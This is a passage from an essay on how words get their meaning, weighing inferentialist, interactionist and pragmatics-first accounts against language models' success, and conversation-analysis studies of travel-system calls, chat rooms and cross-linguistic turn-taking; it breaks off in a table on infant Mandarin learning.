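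On Brandom's account, a word's meaning depends on which inferences are good when another word replaces it. We can infer "Benjamin Franklin moved" from "Benjamin Franklin walked", but not the reverse. We can infer "The inventor of the lightning rod invented bifocals" from "Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals", and vice versa, because the two subjects refer to the same man. Brandom uses this difference to explain what makes a word a name or a predicate. Someone who has learned which replacements are good can apply them in sentences she has never heard.

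Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that inferential roles don't combine as meanings do. Suppose a farmer thinks that brown cows are dangerous. He will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. So the role of the phrase doesn't come from the roles of its parts, whereas its meaning surely comes from their meanings. One way out is to count only inferences that hold purely because of meaning, such as the step from "brown cow" to "cow". But many philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that there is a clean line between those inferences and the rest.

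Brandom took another way out in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He begins with which claims are incompatible with which, and defines the rest from there:

- p entails q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. "This is a first-class stamp" entails "This is a stamp" because whatever rules out its being a stamp also rules out its being a first-class one.
- A claim is incompatible with "not p" exactly when it entails p.

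The role of "not p" depends on what entails p, and so on other sentences besides p. The roles of simple sentences, taken together, determine the roles of more complex ones, so speakers can understand new sentences even if the meaning of each doesn't come from its own parts alone. Brandom worked this out for "not", "and" and "necessarily". Extending it to ordinary phrases such as "brown cows" or "my brother's unpaid stamps" would take much more work.

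### Grammar as a set of actions

*Action coordination and learning in dialogue*, by Eshghi, Howes and Gregoromichelaki, keeps rules of combination but treats each word as an instruction for changing a structure that speaker and hearer are building as they go. Their formalism, Dynamic Syntax with Type Theory with Records, builds this structure as a small tree. Each node carries either a piece of content or a requirement for content that hasn't arrived yet, and a pointer marks the node that speaker and hearer are working on.

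There are three basic types of content: *e* for an individual, *t* for something sentence-like, and *e → t* for a predicate, which needs an individual to make a *t*. The word "John" carries an instruction to put John at the pointer's node if that node requires an *e*, and otherwise to abort. The sentence "John arrives" is then parsed as follows.

| Step | What happens | Where the pointer is afterwards |
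|---|---|---|
| Start | The tree requires a *t*, made of an *e* and an *e → t* | The *e* node |
| "John" | The word finds a node that requires an *e* and fills it | The *e* node |
| Completion | Nothing is missing here, so the pointer moves up | The top node |
| Anticipation | The top node still lacks a predicate, so the pointer moves down | The *e → t* node |
| "arrives" | The word supplies a function that turns any individual into an arriving by that individual | The *e → t* node |
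| Completion and elimination | The pointer moves up, and the function applies to John | The top node, with an arriving by John |

"Arrives John" fails in this small grammar because "arrives" is applied at a node that requires an individual. The instruction for "John" works at any node of the right type, whether John loves or is loved. A learner who has the instructions for "John loves the girl" therefore has everything needed for "The girl loves John", a pattern that Fodor and Pylyshyn said only symbols could explain.

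Speaking and listening use the same actions, so two people can build one sentence. If A says "John" and hesitates, both have a tree with the pointer at the empty predicate node, and B can say "arrives?" from there without starting a new sentence. Eshghi and colleagues quote a case from the British National Corpus in which A says "I'm pretty sure that the", B offers "programmed visits?", and A takes up the phrase, says yes, and goes on to say they'll have been debt inspections. After "the", the structure needs a noun. B supplies one as the speaker, while A, now the listener, adds the same noun to the same place. If grammar only described whole sentences in one person's head, we would need a separate explanation of how B could finish A's sentence.

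Each participant also keeps two markers on the record of steps so far. One marks the point she has given evidence of reaching, and the other marks the point her partner has given evidence of reaching. When A says "The doctor" and B says "mhm", B's marker catches up with A's. When A says "The doctor examined me" and B asks "Chorlton?", B goes back to "the doctor" and opens a new branch there. A's reply, "No, Fitzgerald", abandons that branch and opens another. Correction is therefore part of the grammar rather than something people do when grammar fails.

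Fodor could fairly say that he has won the argument, because the theory has types, fixed contributions from words and a rule for applying functions to arguments. But Eshghi and colleagues dispute what the labels stand for. They hold that "john" abbreviates the many ways in which someone could interact with John, that recognising a dog means predicting how an encounter with it could go, and that a label has no content beyond the further steps it permits. This would make the theory both systematic and pragmatics-first, but the formalism contains the labels and not the interactions they abbreviate. Anyone who reads "john" as an ordinary symbol for John can use the same grammar.

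In *Language and Cognition as Distributed Process Interactions*, Gregoromichelaki, Eshghi and colleagues admit a bigger problem, which is that AI systems succeed at language without any of the grammar formalisms that linguists have devised. They add that "it is hard to envisage more damaging evidence against such approaches". One of their responses is to replace the labels in the tree with vectors and tensors learned from data.

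### Language games as data structures

Worden keeps both the symbols and the practices. He represents a word, a gesture or a whole exchange as a feature structure, which is a tree of nodes with properties attached. Part of the tree describes sounds and the rest describes a situation. In his account, we understand something by *unifying* structures, which means merging them so that the result contains everything in both without repetition.

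In the stamps example, the words contribute "the customer asks about stamps", and a learned game contributes "in a shop, when a customer asks about some item, settle which kind". Unification matches "some item" with stamps and yields "settle which kind of stamps". The same game works for batteries because the item is a blank. The blank comes from learning, the complementary operation, in which the mind compares several exchanges and keeps only what they share. This also matters for the diner who forgot his wallet, because a single episode gives a learner nothing to compare.

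In Worden's account, a structure that carries *I* bits of information covers a set of situations whose probability is about 2<sup>−I</sup>, so 3 bits corresponds to about one in eight and 10 bits to about one in a thousand. Unification adds only the information it must, so it gives the most probable interpretation that fits both the words and the game.

Worden (2024), *The Evolution of Language and Human Rationality*, gives the example of the Greeting Game, in which A says "Hello" and B says "Hello". Even this exchange requires that both people be there for a while and that neither be fully occupied with eating, skiing or somebody else. They also need roughly comparable status, some acquaintance or reason to cooperate, and no enmity. If B says nothing, an onlooker may infer that A is entitled to feel offended, or that B is too grand to reply or is stupid. According to Worden, the learned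 structure includes all of this, and people match it in a fraction of a second without deliberating.

He also offers a proof of a kind, the "communication guarantee" in *A Unified Theory of Language*. If a speaker turns a meaning into sounds by unifying constructions A, B, C and D in that order, a listener who unifies the same constructions in reverse order will recover the same meaning. An online demonstration does this for 40 words of English. However, the guarantee only covers people who have the same constructions, and Eshghi and colleagues think that no two people share quite the same language. They think this is why conversation needs constant correction.

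Worden's account may not count as pragmatics-first. He thinks that exchanges of gestures and turns came before speech in evolution, and that grammar grew out of the same mechanism. But his structures describe situations in the world, and those for conversation contain nodes such as "X thinks that" and "X wants that". He can explain new sentences because he accepts two things Wallis rejects, symbols that stand for things and a theory of other minds. The mind reading he describes differs from the kind that Perrault and Allen programmed only in its speed.

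### Absent things, truth and circularity

A customer might ask whether the shop had stamps last Easter. Neither the stamps nor Easter is present when she asks, so she can't be responding to either. Wallis can explain some cases of absence. When people see an ambulance pass one window, they expect to see it through the next, and he explains this without any idea of a lasting object, because flashing lights in the first window have always been followed by flashing lights in the second. But if the lights don't appear, someone may ask, "Where did it stop?" That question is about an ambulance nobody can see, and a link between the two windows doesn't include a location for it. Wallis would say that the asker has learned to think in terms of things. That may be so, but then most adult conversation has to be explained by the later stage of his theory.

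Truth raises a related difficulty. One of Wallis's own examples is the AI-generated advice to put glue on pizza. He says that the system was performing the practice of convincing, and doing it well. Yet the advice was false. Two answers can therefore be equally good moves in a practice when only one of them is true, so knowing the practice doesn't amount to knowing what would make an answer true. A defender can appeal to a wider practice that includes cooking and eating, in which people would soon find that glue doesn't work on pizza. This reply works less well for "There was a supernova here before there were people", because no practice would ever go wrong if that sentence were false.

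Brandom holds that calling a claim true means taking on the same commitment oneself. He also explains talk of reference through commitments. Suppose a clerk mistakes second-class stamps for first-class ones, and a customer remarks, "He believes of these second-class stamps that they're first class." The words after "of" express what the customer accepts, and the words after "that" express what the clerk accepts. Saying what someone's belief is *about* therefore records both people's commitments in one sentence. Critics reply that everyone who tracks these commitments could agree and be wrong. Brandom answers that each of them already distinguishes between what people take to be correct and what is correct, although he thinks nobody can step outside the practice of tracking commitments to compare the two.

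Wallis's proposal is still circular. He says situations are the same when they enable the same practices, but a learner can apply that test only by already knowing the practices. The public nature of practices doesn't solve this problem. He is right that onlookers can see someone walk up to a cash machine, but they also see countless other features of the scene.

Eshghi and colleagues offer the beginnings of a better reply, since they tell types apart by the next steps that each makes available. Computer scientists have a standard procedure for deciding which states of a machine are equivalent, and it shows how such a definition can avoid circularity. Suppose someone can ask for a stamp at a post office, a corner shop or a model post office in a museum. The procedure starts by treating all three places as the same. At the first two, the clerk responds to the request by asking which class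 of stamp, while at the museum the request gets a laugh, so the procedure separates the museum from the others. Handing over a parcel works at the post office but not, let's say, at the corner shop, so it separates those too. Two situations count as the same when no further action would separate them.

The procedure needs a starting stock of actions and outcomes that the learner can already tell apart. Wallis could explain how the learner does this by appealing to detectors like the child's for liftable stones. The procedure also needs more trials than any child will make, so it shows only that the definition is coherent. A pragmatist might welcome the result that "Is this the same practice?" has no answer until someone says what they are trying to do. For example, the corner shop and the post office are the same for buying stamps but different for sending parcels.

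### Can anyone learn meaning from text alone?

Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared a system that defines symbols by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, which concern things outside language. Their argument has three steps:

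1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something that isn't form.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. So the model has no way to learn meaning from them.

To illustrate this, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages very well, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well. Then the islander writes that an angry bear is chasing her, and asks what to do with the sticks she has. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

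Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't refute the first step, but it suggests that the story works partly because the octopus has read so little. Two islanders don't write much about bears, whereas the text used to train a language model includes park rangers' instructions, hunting manuals and news reports. The second step is out of date for many systems, which learn from images and the results of running code as well as from text. Bender and Koller allowed for this, saying that a model trained on both programs and their outputs would have more than form to learn from.

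Pragmatics-first writers mostly dispute the first step. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes a reply by Reto Gubelmann, for whom the meaning of an utterance comes from a community's norms of use. On this view, the norms leave traces in what people write, so a model can learn them from text and needs nothing further to grasp meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, which text does reveal. For example, seeing a first-class stamp does little to show what first class is. Gregoromichelaki and colleagues deny that form and meaning are separate, and regard both as abstractions from one process of interaction. This doesn't make them more favourable to language models, since text leaves out most of that process.

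Wallis argues that most of what people write down describes practices. A model trained on such text learns that people pat cats and pay attention when a cat catches a mouse, and that cats knock things off window sills. However, a reader can learn the description of a practice without learning how to do it. In October 2026 he claimed that language models have no grounding problem, because practices consist of activities and activities are internal to the system. That holds for his simulated robot, whose tokens record its own movements, but a language model's tokens record pieces of other people's text. He concedes as much in the same paper when he suggests that models recommend glue because they have never tasted it.

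In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues ranked learners by how much of the world they can access. Their five "world scopes" are small collections of text, the written web, perception, action in an environment, and social life. They remark that nobody can learn a language by listening to the radio. That is true of children, but no child has heard trillions of words, so it doesn't settle what a machine could learn that way. The scopes also don't specify which words need which kind of experience. A pragmatics-first account reverses their order, since it holds that children begin with social interaction.

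*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, treats the problem mathematically. Its learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, but it never sees the values themselves. This idealises reading a huge amount of text full of true assertions, such as lines of code stating that 2 + 2 equals 4. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression so that two expressions have the same representation if and only if they have the same meaning.

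The learner can always succeed for languages in which each expression has the same value in every context, as in arithmetic without variables. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents the given expression by the first one with the same value. If "4" comes before every other expression with that value, then "2 + 2", "3 + 1" and "4" all get the representation "4".

The guarantee no longer holds once an expression's value can change with context. In a simplified example, suppose a programming language has a hidden constant M, which is either a whole number or infinite, and the learner must find out whether "n < M" is true for every n. It tries values of n up to a million, and the answer is always yes. M may be infinite or a million and one, and the two possibilities require different representations. However many questions the learner asks, it will always have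 failed to tell some pair of languages apart.

Natural languages are full of expressions that depend on context, so Merrill and colleagues' result counts against the view that text guarantees meaning. But in this example, someone who could observe the value of "n < M" directly for each n would also be stuck, because they could check only finitely many cases. The difficulty is much like Kripke's, because no finite record, whether of text or of experience, fixes what happens in cases nobody has tried. People communicate without a guarantee of meaning, so its absence doesn't show that a model can't learn enough to do the same. The positive result also calls for caution, because the learner knows which expressions agree without knowing what any of them is about. Piantadosi and Hill would count that as full success, while Harnad would count it as no success at all.

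### Why pragmatics-first writers disagree about language models

The writers in this last group agree that meaning comes from what people do together, yet their verdicts on language models differ.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue from an enactivist position that enthusiasts make two unfounded assumptions, that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data could contain all of it. They see language as a way of acting, so there is no finished object to model. Acting in this way requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that something is at stake for the speaker and things may go badly. They conclude that language models aren't linguistic agents because they have none of these. One of their examples is "algospeak", the code words people on social media use to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill".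 The words change as the filters catch up, and people who get them wrong can lose their accounts. A model could easily learn or invent code words, but it has nothing at stake in using them because it has no account to lose.

The example shows a real difference between people and models, but it's less clear that the difference concerns understanding. Someone with nothing at stake, such as a bored moderator reading the posts, still understands "unalive". Birhane and McGann could reply that the moderator has had plenty at stake in the rest of her life, but then stakes matter for how she came to understand language, not for each thing she understands.

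Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, combines Wittgenstein on rules with Brandom on scorekeeping and concludes that understanding is a status within a shared practice. People have this status when others can challenge what they say, withdraw their entitlement to say it, and make them bear the consequences. His account does not require a body or a life. In an exchange between a person and a language model, he argues, only the person judges whether the output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it counts for something only if people take it up. All this would be equally true of a better model, so no improvement in its behaviour could show that it understands. He leaves open whether future institutions could give such systems a standing of their own.

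Fenoglio's view explains why it sounds odd to blame a chatbot, but it makes small children a hard case. Amara isn't accountable for much when she says "duck", and Grandad supplies nearly all the meaning. If she is becoming a participant because adults correct her and gradually hold her to what she says, it is unclear why the corrections a model gets in post-training don't count as a start. Fenoglio could answer that nobody expects the model to answer for itself later, but that depends on how people treat models, which they could change.

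Wallis's argument assumes less than the others. When he says that models "do" language without understanding it, he means that they can make the next move in a practice but don't think in terms of things. He attributes their failures to missing experience, as with the glue, or to missing cognitive tools. A model may know that Charles is a king and how to help people with a website, but not know how to help King Charles use an NHS website without offending him. Wallis suggests studying how people manage such encounters and teaching models the missing practice.

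Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes like these conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. He builds on the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two senses of "representation". A fuel gauge represents because its needle varies with the amount of petrol, while a claim represents because of its role in reasoning, where people can draw conclusions from it and object to it. A language model might do well at the second kind of representation with only indirect contact with the world, which would make both Harnad and Gubelmann partly right.

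That helps with reference, but Birhane and McGann, Fenoglio and Wallis disagree mainly about whether someone who reliably makes the right next move is thereby taking part in the practice. Wallis says yes, at least for the level of language that he thinks comes first. Birhane and McGann say that a participant must also have something to lose, and Fenoglio says that a participant must answer to others. The builders' game is consistent with all three views, because the child who fetches slabs makes the right moves, can be hurt by a dropped slab, and is told off when she brings a block. Language models separate these features for the first time. Wallis's verdict depends most on what models turn out to be able to do. No test score could change Fenoglio's verdict, because his criterion isn't about performance.

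## What transcripts of real conversations show

All these arguments assume that a conversation has right and wrong next moves. In the late 1960s the American sociologist Harvey Sacks, working with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, began to study recordings of ordinary talk to find out what those moves are. Their method, conversation analysis, supplies much of the evidence for pragmatics-first accounts.

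In conversation analysis, the analyst starts with a recording of talk that would have taken place anyway. She transcribes it herself in Jefferson's notation, which records pauses in tenths of a second, overlaps, audible breaths, and rises and falls in pitch. She then picks an episode and asks of each turn why the speaker did this, in this way, at this point. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (Wallis, 2023) explains the method to computer scientists, who mostly work with large samples and averages. Wallis and his colleagues had looked at the method in about 2000 but gave it up because its classic form did not allow talk of mental attitudes, which struck them as behaviourist. He returned to it through ethnomethodology, the study of the common-sense methods that members of a community use to understand one another. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, had researchers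 break everyday norms on purpose, which often made the people around them upset and angry.

### Pairs, preferences and the fate of a turn

A greeting calls for a greeting, and a question calls for an answer. Conversation analysts call such pairs of turns adjacency pairs. The first part doesn't guarantee the second, but it changes how people take whatever comes next, even silence. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, quote a telephone caller who asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday "by any chance". Two seconds pass, and the caller answers his own question with "Probably not." He took the silence as a no because it came when an answer was due.

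The expectation is strong enough that people can make sense of near nonsense. Wallis borrows an example from the linguists Suzanne Eggins and Diana Slade, in which A asks what's floating in the wine and B says there aren't any other solutions. Most readers will quickly think of an explanation, perhaps that B couldn't get the cork out and pushed it into the bottle.

Some second parts are "preferred", a term that describes the shape of the exchange rather than anyone's wishes. People can accept an invitation immediately, in a word. In one of Wallis's borrowed transcripts, a speaker takes much longer to turn down a cup of coffee. The speaker hesitates, says the offer is awfully sweet, doubts that a visit is possible this morning, and explains about an advertisement in the paper and having to stay near the phone. Dispreferred responses typically come with this sort of delay, thanks and excuse.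 Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to go with dispreferred responses, and that in experiments a gap of 600 milliseconds was enough to make listeners suspect one.

From Paul Seedhouse, who studied talk in language classrooms, Wallis takes the idea that a turn can meet one of three fates:

1. It goes *seen but unnoticed*, as when someone answers a question or returns a greeting.
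2. The hearer notices it and *accounts for* it, which means finding a reason why the speaker said it there.
3. The hearer can't account for it, and the speaker risks a *sanction*, which can be anything from an irritated tone to the end of the conversation.

Wallis gives an example of a sanction from 2000, when his group had a person stand in for a computer and give directions around a university campus. One of the researchers called and asked to book a table for two. The stand-in replied, "You have called the University of Melbourne. How can I help?" Wallis interprets this as a threat to hang up.

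Which of the first two fates a turn meets depends on the size of the unit of analysis. Wallis puts "First or second class?" in the second group because it doesn't answer the customer's question. But Merritt found that servers often reply to questions with questions, and a customer who knows how people buy stamps would notice nothing odd. The clerk's question departs from the norm if the unit is a question and its answer, but if the unit is the whole practice of buying stamps, it is the normal next step and needs no accounting for. A pragmatics-first account has to use the larger unit, since it claims that people recognise whole practices.

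### Two calls to a travel system

Wallis's main study of transcripts (Wallis 2008) is dated 2023 online, but *Interaction Studies* published it in December 2008, and the calls it analyses date from 2001. Its complaints about the state of the art are therefore about form-filling systems, not large language models.

The calls come from Communicator, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Eight organisations, including AT&T, IBM and MIT, built telephone systems that let a driver arrange flights, hotels and hire cars by voice. The corpus contains transcripts of 1,684 calls. When a survey asked participants whether they would like to use the system regularly, 1,314 gave a rating: 495 agreed, 196 had no opinion and 623 disagreed, 390 of them completely. Wallis says that over a quarter of calls left the user not wanting to use the system regularly, which matches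 only those who disagreed completely. Counting everyone who disagreed, the figure is 47%.

Wallis wanted to know what had gone wrong in the Communicator calls. He assumed that people swear at a machine as a sanction, so an analyst can find the swearing and read back to the turn that the machine failed to account for. Only three calls contained unmistakable swear words. Another project on automated telephone services had found recognisably annoyed callers in about 2% of calls, a rate that would have meant around thirty of the Communicator calls. Wallis suspects that the Communicator callers behaved themselves because they knew researchers were watching.

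He then searched for the phrase "start over", which he thought people rarely say to each other, and found it in 239 calls, or 14%. One caller said it thirteen times. The count is limited as evidence of annoyance, because in one of the calls he analyses, the system's opening message tells callers to say "start over" if they get confused. Wallis also found that speech recognition errors were a big factor in callers' decisions to start again. Not every use of the phrase can be a sanction, then, but the search found him many troubled calls to read, and he reports two of them turn by turn.

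In the first, a woman wants to fly from Duluth, Minnesota, to Chicago. The system recognises "Duluth" as "Toulouse" and asks when she wants to leave Toulouse. She says "November second", pauses, begins "twenty s–" and breaks off. The system asks what time she wants to leave, gets no answer and repeats the question. She asks for late morning and American Airlines. When the system reads back a trip from Toulouse, Minnesota, on 2 November, she says no, so it checks the details one by one. She confirms Toulouse, Minnesota (presumably hearing the "Duluth" she expects), confirms Chicago, rejects the date and gives 29 November instead. The system tells her that no records match and, in the same turn, asks whether she wants to leave on a different date. "No!" she says, with her pitch rising. The system asks whether she would like to start over.

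A program that only updates its information handles each of these turns as an entry on a booking form.

| Moment in the call | What the form holds afterwards | What the form has no place for |
|---|---|---|
| "November second", then "twenty s–" | Date: 2 November | She has begun to correct herself |
| No answer about the time | Time: empty | Something may be wrong at her end |
| "Yes!" to Toulouse, Minnesota | Origin: Toulouse, confirmed | The city and the state don't go together |
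| "No!" to a different date | Date: 29 November, unchanged | She doubts the result, and the system hasn't explained it |

The final exchange is faultless by the form's standards. The database held no matching flight, and changing one of the search terms is a sensible way to find one. But the caller has asked a travel service to book a trip, so "no records" is a dispreferred response, and the system gives it without hesitation, apology or reason. Wallis interprets her "No!" as the sanction. He considers the usual explanation from politeness theory, that the system threatened her "face" by narrowing her options, but he is uneasy with it because callers don't reason in terms of face.

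He suggests two better replies. The system could have said that it could find flights to Toulouse only through London or Paris, and the caller would have spotted the mistake at once. Or it could have said that it had found no records, added "Umm" and let her speak next. Anything she said would have concerned the booking, and she knew much more than the system about flights from Duluth.

Wallis also argues that better speech recognition isn't the answer, since the caller made the same mistake as the machine. That doesn't follow, because a system that had recognised "Duluth" would presumably have found her a flight. The call does show that the confirmation step failed to catch the error, and that the system missed a second chance to catch it when the search returned nothing.

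The second caller wants to fly from Atlanta to London. The system offers a United flight at 6.55 in the evening and asks if that would be OK. Instead of answering yes or no, he says he prefers British Airways. The system finds no British Airways flights and offers the United flight again. When he declines, it invites him to ask for an earlier or later flight, or a different airline. This is a gentler response to a similar impasse, and he stays calm. He asks about British Airways twice more while the system starts on a list of fourteen other flights. Then he says, "No, give me the original." The system responds to the "no" and offers the next flight on its list. When he tells it to go back, it returns to the previous item. He then tries "start over", which the system recognises only when he says the two words separately.

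According to Wallis, the question about the United flight had stayed open. The caller set it aside to find out why a search for flights to London turned up nothing on British Airways, then came back to answer it, much as the child in Mann's dialogue keeps coming back to food. "The original" could also have meant the first of the fourteen flights, but few English speakers would take it that way. To get this right, a system needs a record of which questions are still open, and Wallis has written programs meant to track such changes of topic. The two calls are not a controlled comparison of blunt and gentle wording, since the callers and their requests differ, and the second man also ends up starting over.

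### Greetings that nobody returned

In his 2022 paper, Wallis applied the same method to the NPS corpus, a collection of online chat room messages. One session had roughly 100 users, about half of whom said nothing. About 20 entered with "hi" or something equally uninformative. As an English speaker, Wallis predicted that others would return these greetings, but most got no reply. One user waited a while, typed "thanks for the no hello" and left.

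Wallis concludes that he and this user know the norms of English speakers in general but not those of this particular community. The rules of turn-taking suggest a more specific explanation. According to Levinson and Torreira, a speaker who selects the next speaker must stop and let that person start. If the speaker selects nobody, anyone may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may go on. Someone who types "hi" to a room of a hundred people selects nobody, so the silence breaks no rule. Other openings in the room fit this explanation. "hi how is everyone tonight" got no response, whereas "where from User12?" named a person and got an answer, though a dismissive one ("somewhere in the USA"). One man opened with "37 m wv" (aged 37, male, West Virginia). That gave another user a reason to select herself, and she asked which part of the state he lived in.

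A norm can exist even if people often ignore it, and the complaint about the missing hello is some evidence of a norm here. But only one of about 20 greeters complained. If an answered greeting confirms the norm and an unanswered one shows only that the analyst belongs to a different community, no chat log could count against the theory.

Chat rooms also separate the turns in a pair. In one exchange between two lovers, a single turn contains "lol" and "oh no", which respond to different earlier messages, and both people keep the threads separate without trouble. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start to clear up a misunderstanding but don't finish. Findings about speech don't automatically apply to writing, which is where most text-based learners get their evidence.

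### Whose intuition counts?

Wallis judges by ear that the woman from Duluth is indignant and that the system is rude, and he is sure which flight "the original" refers to. A sceptic could object that he chose the calls himself and made the judgements that support his theory.

His reply uses an example from the conversation analyst Paul ten Have. Someone who watches a few sparrows learns about sparrows. She relies on common sense to identify them, but so does a statistician who assembles a sample of a thousand. In the same way, a competent speaker can tell what a turn is doing. Only the theory an analyst builds on these judgements needs testing, and readers can listen to the recordings and disagree. One of Wallis's own examples is open to such disagreement. He says later turns show that the woman meant 22 November when she broke off, but in his transcript she goes on to ask twice for the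 29th.

This is a reasonable defence of intuitions about what a turn does, but not of intuitions about how often people do something, as the unanswered greetings showed. Two examples also aren't enough to determine how many of the 623 dissatisfied ratings had the same cause, and Wallis leaves that question open.

The next speaker's response is a better check on an analyst's interpretation than the analyst's own ear. The caller's "Probably not" shows that he took two seconds of silence as a refusal. In a call to a machine, the check works in only one direction. The woman's responses show how she understood the system, but the system's next turn reveals nothing about the tone of her "No!", because the program registered the word and not its pitch. The claim that she was indignant therefore rests on how Wallis, and anyone else who plays the recording, hears her.

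### Timing and repair in many languages

Larger studies use measurements and several trained coders to test whether the patterns that analysts found in English occur in other languages. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses to yes/no questions in ten languages, from major world languages to those of traditional indigenous communities. Speakers of all ten avoided both long gaps and overlaps. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports average response times ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, with a mean of 208 for the whole sample. In every language, people were quicker to confirm than to disconfirm, as the idea of preference predicts.

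In *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) looked at every change of speaker in two-person talk, not only at answers to questions. Across 674,223 changes of speaker in 24 languages, the average gap was 59 milliseconds, and in 46% of cases the new speaker began slightly before the old one had finished. Most overlaps are very short. In 38 hours of American telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found both people speaking at once only 3.8% of the time, even though 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap. Of 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73% involved a small token of attention or agreement, such as "yeah" or "right".

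Turn-taking also varies between languages and between speakers. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Australian language, based on only 62 pairs. Cavalcanti and Skantze (2025), in *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking*, found notable differences between individual speakers of American English but only small effects of age and sex.

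Repair has the most detailed cross-linguistic evidence. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, collected informal conversations among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 families, one of them Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 occasions on which a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said, or one every 1.4 minutes. Three kinds of signal made up 92% of cases on average:

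- an open request, such as "Huh?", which doesn't say what the trouble is;
- a restricted request, such as "Who?", which picks out the part that needs fixing;
- a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", which proposes a solution for the other person to confirm.

People in all 12 languages chose among these ways of signalling a problem in much the same way. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% normally and 78% with noise, but it fell below 20% when a first attempt at repair had failed. In general, listeners were as specific as they could be, which saves the other person work. As a result, the signal and the fix together were about as long as the turn that caused the problem. *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* found that even the word used to make an open request has roughly the same form in 31 languages.

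When a travel system told a woman it had her departing from Toulouse, Minnesota, and asked if that was right, it was making a restricted offer, the most specific kind of signal. Such an offer works only if the other person hears it correctly.

These studies also bear on the charge about intuition. Dingemanse and colleagues had their coders classify the same English data and kept only the categories on which the coders agreed well enough (at least 75% agreement, or a score of 0.66 on a standard measure that allows for chance). The classification still depends on human judgement, but that of several people rather than one. Some findings, such as the timing of gaps, need very little judgement.

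### One transcript, several mechanisms

This is strong evidence that people organise talk by sequence, so that what a turn does depends on where it comes. It doesn't show that they do this without representing meanings or intentions. The early conversation analysts left mental states out of their analyses as a matter of method, not because they had found that speakers do without them. Wallis explains the second call by saying that the caller doesn't believe there are no British Airways flights and wants to find out why. He could reply that beliefs and wants are part of how people explain behaviour, not part of what produces it, but the recording doesn't favour either view.

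The speed of replies in conversation does not rule out mind reading, because listeners can start interpreting a turn before it ends. Levinson and Torreira point out that a speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare a word, while the usual gap between turns is about 200. A listener therefore has no time to wait until the other person stops before starting a chain of inferences like the one Perrault and Allen programmed. But according to *Timing in Conversation*, a customer in a café may need to hear little more than "What can ...?" to know that the barista is ready to take an order. A quick reply is possible whether listeners work out early what kind of action a turn performs and roughly what it is about, as Levinson and Torreira think, or the customer recognises the practice of ordering coffee, as Wallis would say.

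Researchers are similarly divided over repair. Dingemanse and colleagues think it reveals a full theory of mind, since it lets people track differences between what they and others know. That seems too strong for "Huh?", which a listener could say just because she didn't catch something. "She had a boy?" fits the claim better, though it too might be a guess about the words rather than the speaker's thoughts.

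Ethnomethodology, the tradition that brought Wallis to conversation analysis, also contains an objection to his theory of memory. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry* summarises a 1971 chapter by Lawrence Wieder, one of Garfinkel's first students, who held that people establish meanings on the spot, in situations where others can correct them, rather than storing and retrieving them. If he is right, remembered sequences are no better a model of understanding than stored formulas.

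The cross-linguistic results favour some pragmatics-first accounts over others. The patterns that recur everywhere are very general, such as quick alternation of turns, answers after questions, and three ways of asking for a repair. People use them whatever the topic. This fits Levinson's proposal of an "interaction engine" that evolved before speech better than it fits a store of particular episodes. It also fits Wallis's suggestion that answering and waiting for the next question may be innate. But the practices most central to Wallis's theory, such as buying stamps, are local, and studies of turn-taking and repair weren't designed to show how anyone learns them. To find out whether a listener relies on the speaker's intentions or on the usual course of events, researchers need to create situations where the two lead to different replies.

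## What experiments with children and adults show

Psychologists have created situations of this kind in the laboratory, mostly for small children. They have also tested a more basic assumption of pragmatics-first accounts, that children learn language by taking part in interactions. If that's right, a baby should learn much less from the same speech when nobody is there to respond.

### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

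Young babies can hear differences between speech sounds in any language, but between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability for languages nobody around them speaks. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tried to reverse the decline by exposing American nine-month-olds to about five hours of Mandarin.

The babies came to the laboratory 12 times in four weeks. A Mandarin speaker sat about a metre away, read children's books aloud and played with toys, often looking the babies in the eye and using their names. A second group had the same sessions in English. Two more groups got the same Mandarin speakers, books and toys from a DVD, one with picture and sound and the other with sound only. Afterwards, each baby heard a Mandarin syllable repeat until it changed to a similar one, a contrast English doesn't use. Babies who turned their heads at the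 change saw a mechanical toy. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Group | Babies who finished | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Score on the Mandarin contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, live | 10 | about 33,000 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
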